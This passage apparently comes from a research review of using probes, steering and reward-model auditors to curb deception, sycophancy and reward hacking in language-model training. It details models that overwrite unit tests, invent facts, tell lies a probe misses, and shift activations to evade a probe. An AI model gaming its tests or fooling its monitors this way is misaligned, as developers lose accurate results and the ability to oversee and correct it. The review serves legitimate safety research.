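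In the experiments, when the probe caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at a β below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. The training data then contained few missed lies, probably too few for the reward model to learn how they differed from the ones the probe caught.

If that explanation is right, a better reward model could make the result worse. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the exact rewards, which directly reflected which lies the probe had flagged. The probe then had to catch roughly 75% of lies, instead of 60%, for GRPO to produce mostly honest models.

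### Does SOLiD save expert labels?

SOLiD makes sense only if it uses experts better than spot checks do. Take 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. Experts label answers at random until they have found 300 lies, which takes about 3,000 labels. According to Cundy and Gleave, a probe trained on that little data can catch 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful answers, bringing the total to 18,000 expert labels. The alternative is to spend the same number on answers chosen at random:

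| | SOLiD | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Share of lies that experts see | 80% | 15% |
| Average reward for a lie | −0.4 | 1.55 |

The truth earns 1, so random checks would leave lying profitable and SOLiD would not. (Cundy and Gleave print 1.475 instead of 1.55, but their formula gives 1.55.)

In the main experiment, however, half of the answers were lies. With a probe that caught 80% of them, experts would have had to label 54,600 of 120,000 answers. Checking that many answers at random would catch 46% of lies and lower the average reward for a lie to 0.64, which is less than the reward for a truthful answer. The saving in expert labels therefore depends on lies being rare, which is likely in practice.

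### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The effect of size was hard to predict because larger models represent lies more clearly, which helps the probe, but larger reward models may also be better at learning which lies the probe misses.

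The researchers used an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The same β allows different amounts of change in models of different sizes, so they set a target of 0.15 for the KL divergence and had a PID controller adjust β during training. Nguyen and colleagues used the same type of controller for steering.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. This decline with model size was statistically robust for Llama when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. In Qwen it was noisier, and not significant when the probe caught 70% or less. These figures leave out lies the probe would flag, but these were also fairly rare when the probe was accurate.

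Part of the improvement has little to do with the probe. Larger reward models scored undetected lies higher relative to truthful answers, at least when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, but the final models were more honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, which is the starting point for the final model and has learned only to imitate the preferred answers. It lied less at larger sizes, and the KL penalty kept the final model close to it. Across their experiments, the reference model's honesty and how much the reward model favored undetected lies both helped predict the outcome, usually to a similar degree.

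In the larger models, SOLiD's reinforcement learning with an accurate probe reduced undetected deception below the reference model's level. But a 14% rate of undetected lies is still high, and GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human judges only 86% of the time. Few experiments used the largest model. The KL target of 0.15 was also modest, although it was twice the final KL divergence reported for OLMo 3, an open model trained with similar methods. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that a model allowed to move further would be more likely to find lies that the probe misses.

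### Training without the experts

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version, uses experts only to train the probe. After that, any flagged answer gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. In Cundy and Gleave's example with 120,000 answers, half of them lies, this would save 48,600 expert labels.

The risk comes from false positives. If the probe flags a truthful answer and misses the lie it is paired with, the truthful answer gets a reward of −1 and the lie gets 2, so the lie wins 95% of the time. If the probe flags both, each wins half the time. Under ordinary SOLiD, an expert would restore the truthful answer's reward to 1.

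Cundy and Gleave's first tests showed signs of this problem. SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models when the probe caught 80 to 90% of lies, but deception rose again above 90%, where the threshold was low enough to flag many truthful answers. One model trained with a 95% detection rate lied much more than the others.

The larger study was more encouraging. With probes that caught at least 90% of lies, both versions ended with about 10 to 20% undetected deception. SOLiD-Defer did no worse even when the researchers used a probe from another dataset that wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful answers. They still warn against expecting the two versions to match unless false positives are rare. They also didn't measure how training affected the models' general abilities, and a model that loses reward for many honest answers might become less useful without lying more.

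### A probe on unfamiliar data

Few developers will have thousands of labelled lies from the exact task they are training on. To see what happens without them, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other datasets. One was MASK, the honesty benchmark that Herbster and colleagues used to test steering. The other, TrueFalseFacts, has 612 simple statements, half of them true. They set each probe to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and counted how many truthful answers it flagged:

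| Data used to train the probe | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not tested |

For every 100,000 truthful answers, experts working with Llama would review 300 unnecessarily if the probe came from DolusChat and 14,000 if it came from TrueFalseFacts. With Qwen and MASK, they would review 43,000 to 67,000, and most of the saving in review work would be lost. The trained models were about as honest as with the original probe, so the mismatch mainly affected how many answers experts would have to review.

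Even when the subject stays the same, a probe can become less accurate if a different model writes the answers. DolusChat's answers came from other models. When the researchers trained the probe on those answers but fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on answers it had written itself, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a high proportion of lies. A probe trained on the model's own answers had far fewer false positives. Developers using SOLiD would therefore need to collect new labelled examples from each model, which adds to the expense. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend investing in this data first.

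The SOLiD paper acknowledges that detecting the lies in DolusChat doesn't require activations. Every lie contradicts something in the prompt, so a language model can easily spot it from the text, and the paper says this kind of monitor would probably do better than a probe. The experiments therefore test the effect of using a lie detector to guide labelling, regardless of what the detector reads. Nobody has yet tested SOLiD on lies that the text alone doesn't reveal.

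The labelling was artificial too. Every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie, whereas most real pairs differ mainly in quality. Fixed formulas also replaced the human labellers. They assumed that experts catch every lie and that ordinary raters prefer the lie 73% of the time on every subject, neither of which is true of real people.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

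A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores instead of its training labels. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this before SOLiD. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's own activations to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted its score S from the reward R:

corrected reward = R − λS

Suppose that flattering feedback on a poem has a reward of 3.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, while frank feedback has a reward of 2.5 and a score of −2. The original reward model ranks the flattery higher. With λ at 0.3, the corrected rewards are 2.4 for the flattery and 3.1 for the frank feedback, which reverses the ranking.

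Training the probe took only 398 examples. Some of them showed that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. These were included because a probe trained only on matters of opinion had penalised all agreement. The final probe was 94% accurate on test examples.

In the sycophancy test, a user asked a model for feedback on poems and said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about their opinion. GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion made the feedback more positive. In a separate test, the chat model Starling-LM gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user said they liked the poem and 7% when they said they disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of zero.

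To test the correction, they had another chat model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 answers for each poem and kept the one with the highest reward. The gap grew with the number of answers when they used the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank when they used the corrected reward. With a second reward model, choosing by the original reward already reduced the gap, and the correction reduced it further.

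This is only weak evidence about RLHF, because choosing among finished answers doesn't train the model that writes them. That model had no chance to learn which kinds of flattery the probe misses, whereas the models later trained with GRPO had that chance with lies. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't check whether the chosen feedback was still useful. Some of the probe's training examples were also about poems.

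### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take a similar approach but choose no penalty strength. They find a direction p by difference of means, for example between long and short correct answers, and remove it from the reward model's last activation before the final layer turns it into a reward. This is directional ablation, applied to the reward model instead of the model that writes the answers. If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the new reward is

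r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The term w · p is the change in reward for each unit along the direction. If a long answer has a projection of 3 and w · p is 0.4, removing the direction lowers the answer's reward by 1.2. If the reward model penalises length and w · p is −0.4, removing the direction raises the reward by 1.2.

That second case was common. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing correct answers of about 170 and 480 words with incorrect ones of about 180. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer models, trained not to favour length, penalised the long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both errors. When the reward models then chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

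The same method reduced an excessive penalty for hedged answers and, in some models, a preference for options in a particular position. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. One test had reward models score answers with different stated levels of confidence, and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. Complete removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a Llama-based one. Removing only half of the component left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

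This method did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a direction that represents agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so a reward model still needs to give it some weight.

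This doesn't contradict Papadatos and Freedman's result, since feedback on a poem has no correct answer that the penalty could push the model away from. But it makes their method look less promising for factual questions, where reward models often favor agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts that contained a misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a substantial share of the prompts.

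### When no single label is wrong

Expert review can correct a bad label only if an expert can see that it is bad. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an expert could not. The researchers asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions that it could answer, then objected to the correct answer. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet the preference data contained almost no such conversations, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

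The cause was which model had written each answer. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo apparently learned this tendency through DPO along with the difference in quality, although the tendency wasn't visible in any single pair. When Blank and colleagues trained only on such pairs, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

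They then tried using activations to filter the training data. They subtracted the model's average activation on the test questions before DPO from its average after DPO, ranked the training pairs by how closely their activation differences matched the direction of this difference, and removed the closest matches. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect, although removing 30,000 this way in earlier work had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

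SOLiD would probably fail here too, because an expert who reviewed a flagged pair would find nothing to correct. Blank and colleagues suggest preventing the problem by having similarly sycophantic models write both answers, for instance by drawing on a large pool of models. These preferences came from a rule about model size and from an AI judge, so the result may not hold for comparisons made by people.

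Better preference data also helps only if the existing data is causing the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), like Yao and colleagues' study, found that much of the sycophancy in open models arises before preference training, and that this training often changes it little. OLMo 3 is evidently an exception, at least when a user objects to a correct answer, but in many models a monitor that improved only the preference labels would come too late to prevent much of the sycophancy.

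### Changing what training learns from the labels

Another option is to leave the labels alone and control which differences between the answers the model learns from. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper, added a penalty to DPO on the same OLMo 3 data:

loss = DPO loss + λν²

ν = (change in preference per unit along v) × (v · h)

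Here v is a sycophancy direction, found by difference of means before DPO. The preference is how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. If an activation has a projection of 2 on v, and each unit along v raises the preference by 0.5, then ν is 1 and the penalty is λ. If training reduces the 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.04λ. The model may still represent sycophancy, but its preferences should no longer depend on it.

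The method kept OLMo-3-7B about as resistant to objections as before DPO, while its average score on six general benchmarks rose almost as much as with ordinary DPO. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or adjusting the reward for each example did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall.

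A model can also lower this penalty by moving the concept away from v, which shrinks the projection. Fel and colleagues therefore checked whether probes could still detect sycophancy after training. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still separated the examples perfectly, so the information had partly moved but not disappeared. But the training used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so the model could not search for new answers that would satisfy the penalty.

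## Can internal signals stop a model from gaming its reward during training?

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover new ways to game an imperfect reward, and training then makes them more common. To counter this, developers can use an internal signal to lower the reward of rollouts it flags (a penalty), leave those rollouts out of the update (screening), or change the model's activations during training (steering).

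### How large does a penalty have to be?

Most of the experiments use programming problems with a simple reward. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests, but a flaw lets the model replace the tests with ones that always pass. Suppose that one of four rollouts does this, and the other three are honest attempts that compile but fail. GRPO then gives these advantages:

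| Response to the hack | Hack's reward | Hack's advantage | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 2.0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 6.0 | −2.5 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Screening | Not used | None | 0 |

The penalty of 1.5 doesn't change the hack's advantage. The hack is still the best rollout in the group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the hack's lead. A penalty of 3.0 gives the hack the same reward as an honest failure, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one rollout had solved the problem honestly, the 3.0 penalty would have given the hack a negative advantage, while screening would still have given it no advantage.

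### A first benchmark with three runs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extends a benchmark that the same researchers published in December 2025. In the original benchmark, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, tried this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers before training.

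| Intervention | Share of answers that hack after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Penalty from a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy | 15% |
| Penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy | 0% |

The simulated monitor used the true labels, with 10% of them flipped at random. The probe did better despite being less accurate, possibly because it detected something that comes before a hack. But these are averages over only three random seeds, and hacking rose sharply in just one of the three runs with the simulated monitor, so a different result in one run could have removed the gap.

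Screening was less reliable. With the same probe, one of three runs ended in hacking. In that run, the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed had a larger influence on each update. When the monitor was a language model, screening failed in two of three runs.

### Ten runs and three tasks

The 2026 study ran every set-up ten times and trained for 400 steps on most tasks instead of 200. It also added two tasks that are closer to what people ask of a chatbot:

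| Task | Reward | How the model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for compiling | Replace the tests |
| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's wrong guess | Agree with the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, and quality | Invent facts |

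The medical task imitates a rater who cares about accuracy but also tends to favor agreement. The researchers did not prompt or fine-tune the model to hack its reward in any of the tasks.

Each task had its own probe, trained on related data from outside the task, such as examples of deception for the programming task. The probe read the activations of the model in training. For comparison, a judge model, Qwen3-235B, read only the text and was given a general description of reward hacking. On the programming task, each flag lowered a rollout's reward by 3.0.

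With either monitor, most programming runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge could solve slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe could solve slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained without the flaw.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this failure. Let s be the share of honest attempts that pass the tests. If every program compiles and every hack works, the average rewards are

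honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3 × false positive rate

hack: 3.5 − 3 × true positive rate

An honest attempt therefore earns more only if

true positive rate − false positive rate > 1 − s

Wong and colleagues put s at about 35% when hacking takes off, so the two rates would have to differ by more than 65 percentage points. Before training, the monitors' rates on programming answers were:

| Monitor | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
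|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Judge | 67% | 4% | 64 points |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 41 points |

By this measure, the judge falls just short and the probe falls well short. Yet even the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as either of them. Its errors were random, so the model could learn nothing from them. Real monitors, however, tend to miss particular kinds of hacks, and the models learned to produce those.

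A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B as the judge.

A probe trained on hacks from the task itself did much better. It caught 92% of hacks in validation and suppressed hacking during training. However, the researchers had to get those examples by first letting three runs learn to hack. That is practical with a small model and a known flaw, but much less so for a developer who doesn't know what the flaw is.

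Easier problems also helped. If the share of honest attempts that pass rises from 20% to 49%, the required difference between the two rates falls from 80 to 51 points. Even without a monitor, an honest success would reduce a hack's advantage, from 1.73 to 1 in the group of four above. When Wong and colleagues made the problems easier by this amount, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

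### A stronger signal is also a better target

A monitor with a larger effect on the reward discourages hacking more, but it also gives the model more to gain from evading it. Wong and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the monitor's score. They then divided the average penalty by the average task reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking began.

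Fewer runs ended in hacking when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65). But a higher ratio also went, more weakly, with larger changes in the model's activations that lowered the probe's score (correlation 0.24). Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking, which is what the GRPO example would suggest.

When the penalty was very strong, rising with the probe's score to as much as 6.0, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only returned its input. False alarms probably started the collapse. A false alarm can lower the reward for an honest but failed attempt to −2.5, while a trivial program that compiles and isn't flagged earns 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the trivial program.

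A run can also look successful while its monitor gets worse. In one run with a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at first, and the model never learned to hack. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing. When the researchers tested it on hacks from other runs, it caught 48%, down from 89% before this training. If the model had discovered the hack later, the probe would have missed about half the cases. Developers would need to test a probe on known hacks throughout training to notice this decline.

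Screening gives the model much less incentive to evade a probe, because it does not penalize flagged rollouts. With screening, the activations did not shift to lower the probe's score. But the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start, and screening with the judge brought no benefit.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, 4 of 10 runs still ended in hacking. They counted a rollout as a hack only if the replacement tests passed and the solution was wrong. Some rollouts replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The model therefore got used to replacing the tests, although it was never rewarded for a hack under that definition.

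### Results on the other two tasks

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard examples with easier ones. They also switched from penalties to screening for the probes and used a more capable judge. The table shows the change in hacking compared with unmonitored training:

| Task | Monitor | Before these changes | After these changes |
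|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw, with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, but the November version reports only that some interventions returned it to its level before training.

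The medical probe produced a good result despite being surprisingly inaccurate. At the threshold used, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Screening can still work with such a probe because only 25% of the sycophantic answers remain, compared with 52% of the others, which roughly halves the odds that a remaining answer is sycophantic. A penalty based on this probe would have applied to almost half of the non-sycophantic answers.

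On biographies, the probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its validation data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. The judge stopped the surge in invented facts but didn't undo all the damage from the flawed reward. With the judge, a checker could confirm 32% of the facts, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% when the reward did not give detail double weight.

Reading activations therefore had no clear advantage over reading text in these experiments. The judge was much larger than the model it monitored, so it took more compute to run but was also better able to recognise a hack. All the results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, and larger models may find subtler hacks.

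### Why hacking comes back

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used an internal signal that needs no examples of hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, small models from Microsoft and Meta, on similar programming problems and let the models edit the tests.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but for about ten steps they mostly wrote real tests that their own solutions failed. They then went back to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that only printed results and could not fail. This happened with all five random seeds.

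Wu and Tang suspected that hacking came back because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, though Llama still did. They then limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Together with the effect of easier problems on Qwen3-4B, this result suggests that developers should check whether a model can earn enough reward honestly before they rely on a monitor.

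### Advantage Modification

To detect hacks, Wu and Tang used a difference-of-means direction for taking shortcuts, which they built from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, the performance target is a number of closed support tickets. One sentence describes a plan to close the tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes a plan to fix the underlying problem.

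The shortcut direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57, so the shortcut direction was not just detecting code style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

Their method, Advantage Modification, compares each rollout's shortcut score with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt:

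z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If z is above zero, the reward r becomes

r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z))

and otherwise it stays the same. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards. In the main experiments, α was 2.

A successful hack earns a reward of 3.5. With α = 2 and a z of 1, σ(z) is 0.73 and the new reward is 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. Since σ(z) is more than 0.5 for any positive z, every rollout with an above-average score loses its whole reward and usually ends up with a negative one. With α = 1, the same hack would keep a reward of 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini hacked 84% of the time with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

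Wu and Tang also tried subtracting 2z from the reward. The same hack would then keep 1.5, so it would still beat an honest failure. The table shows how the methods compared on Phi-4-mini. The researchers measured hacking with write access to the tests and problem-solving without it:

| Training | Hack rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Steering while sampling rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% |
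| Advantage Modification by subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Advantage Modification by multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Trained without write access | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The ranking was the same on Llama, where multiplication reduced the hack rate from 78.9% to 15.1%, compared with 23.6% for the judge. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, multiplication cut hacking from more than 75% to 18% and 16%, but Wu and Tang didn't test a judge there. The advantage over the judge is modest, and they didn't report the spread between runs for this comparison. They also left out trained probes, arguing that a developer would need labelled hacks to train one.

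The formula compares rollouts only within a group, so some always score below average, which might explain the remaining hacks. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt were hacks, those scoring below average would keep their full reward of 3.5. The method should therefore work best while hacking is still rare.

By the same logic, some correct solutions lose their reward in groups without hacks. This should slow learning, but the experiments showed little sign of it. When Phi-4-mini had no write access, it solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

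The paper's description of the shortcut score also seems to contain a mistake. Wu and Tang say they compute the score from the activation at the last token of the prompt. A transformer calculates that activation before generating a response, so it is identical for all rollouts of the same prompt. Every z would be zero, and the method would have no effect. Their analysis of hacking used activations from each rollout, and the training method presumably does too.

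The shortcut direction hardly changed during training without the penalty. When Wu and Tang recalculated it afterward, its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, whether or not the model had learned to hack. They didn't check models trained with the penalty, where the direction may be less stable.

### Steering while the model trains

Steering during training can influence what a model learns rather than the reward it receives. Preventative steering does this by adding the persona vector for an unwanted trait. Persona vectors are difference-of-means directions for traits such as sycophancy. Suppose the training answers are sycophantic enough to require a projection of 2 on the sycophancy direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that projection. If an engineer adds the 2 during fine-tuning, the weights need to change less, and the trait largely disappears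 when the engineer removes the vector.

Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes an unwanted direction from the activations during training, so the model has to learn the task without using it. Both methods have shown promise in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, steering also changes which answers the model writes, and therefore which ones training can reinforce.

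Wu and Tang removed the shortcut direction from Phi-4-mini's activations whenever it was positive, but only while the model sampled its training rollouts. The model still hacked 72.3% of the time after training. They attribute this to the weights, which could still change to produce hacks without the blocked direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by steering Qwen3.5-27B away from reward hacking only at run time, when the weights no longer change.

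Gradient routing is meant to confine an unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that can be deleted. Engineers add two small sets of weights, send the updates from suspected hacks to one of them, and remove that set after training. A researcher with a single graphics card tested whether a steering vector could identify the hacks in Wong and colleagues' programming task.

An early version reduced hacking to zero, but so did a vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves. The researcher had sped up training by inserting hacks written by another model, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own answers. When the model wrote all the answers itself, no vector was precise enough to separate the hacks from the rest.

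The researcher then used the cheating direction only to set the starting values of the two sets of weights. Removing one set after training reduced hacking from 53% to 20%. As a control, the researcher reversed the direction, and hacking still fell to 22%. Each test used only 32 prompts, so the reduction may have had little to do with what the direction represents.

### Signs of overoptimisation in RLHF

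None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model can have many small biases that nobody has listed, whereas researchers can define the flaws in tests and fixed rules exactly. Several studies have therefore looked for internal signs that a language model is overoptimising a learned reward.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found an internal signal of reward hacking in the last layer of the model being trained. They define an activation's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. If (3, −4) enters the layer and (2, 1) comes out, the energy falls from 7 to 3, a loss of 4. This loss grew during RLHF in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it grew most in answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking, such as repetitive or overcautious ones.

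Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = r − η × |energy loss now − energy loss before RLHF|

If the loss for a prompt has risen from 4 to 9 and η is 0.1, the reward falls by 0.5. This calculation doesn't require labeled examples of hacks. GPT-4 compared answers to general instructions from two Llama-3-8B models, one trained this way and the other with a KL penalty. It preferred the first model's answers in 51% of comparisons and the second's in 20%, and the rest were ties.

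It is less clear why the method works. Miao and colleagues prove that a growing energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt, but only until the loss reaches a certain point, after which the limit rises. Even where the limit falls, the actual dependence may not. The penalty also applies to any change in energy, whether the answer has got better or worse. It may work mainly as another way of keeping the model close to its starting point, like the KL penalty.

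A related method uses the same kind of signal to improve the reward model. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The activations of the model being trained helped distinguish overoptimised answers from normal ones. The method feeds these activations to the reward model, which can then adapt as training proceeds.

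### Unusual answers inside the reward model

The reward model's activations can also reveal reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer before scoring it. InfoRM is trained to keep the information that helps predict which answers people prefer and to discard as much of the rest as possible. In the compressed representation, reward-hacked answers were far from the answers the language model gave before RLHF.

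The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number normally varies:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the answer's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of answers from before RLHF. Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, both with a mean of zero, and with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An answer at (4, 0) has a distance of 4, while one at (0, 4) has a distance of only 1.3. If normal answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, 0.03% of them would be at least as far out as the first answer and 41% at least as far out as the second.

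Developers can track the share of answers whose distance is so large that fewer than 1% of normal answers would reach it, and stop training when that share rises sharply. They can also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward. When Llama-2-7B was trained with InfoRM as the reward model, GPT-4 preferred answers produced with this penalty to those produced with a KL penalty by 57% to 13% on requests for help, and by 30% to 24% on prompts that tested harmlessness.

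However, the distance was not a reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model, so a developer would have to train one like InfoRM to use it. It can also flag good answers that are unusual and miss bad ones that are typical. For example, if a model already flatters users before RLHF, more flattery might not stand out. For a more specific diagnosis, *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function by comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF, then uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much each feature contributes to hacking.

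Lambert gives a reason to be cautious about new penalties of this kind. Many alternatives to the KL penalty have disappeared by the next generation of models. They often stabilise a particular experiment but then turn out to be unnecessary.

### An auditor for the reward model

The most direct test of an internal monitor in RLHF comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a small classifier, the auditor, to recognise from a reward model's activations when an answer exploits the reward model. The examples of exploitation came from a second language model that they had trained to find such answers. During RLHF, the auditor's estimate A that an answer is genuine reduces the reward:

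corrected reward = R × A^γ

With γ = 1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 and an A of 0.1 gets only 0.2. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model trained on human preferences. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
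| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| PPO with InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| PPO with the reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The auditor removed almost all of the sycophancy that PPO had added, and the model stayed nearly as helpful. The other methods reduced helpfulness much more. The results were similar for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and when the reward favoured long answers. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries grew from an average of 142 tokens to 341 with PPO alone, but only to 157 with the auditor.

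Much of the benefit came from finding the exploits, because retraining the reward model on them without an auditor reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1%. The auditor lowered it by another 6.7 points and avoided most of the loss in helpfulness. The researchers checked the auditor's examples of genuine answers against a better measure of quality, a measure that developers may not have for every task.

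The formula can backfire with ordinary reward models, which can give negative scores. Multiplying a reward of −2.0 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, which would favour the suspicious answer. A developer would first have to shift the scores above zero, and the size of the shift would change how severe the correction is.

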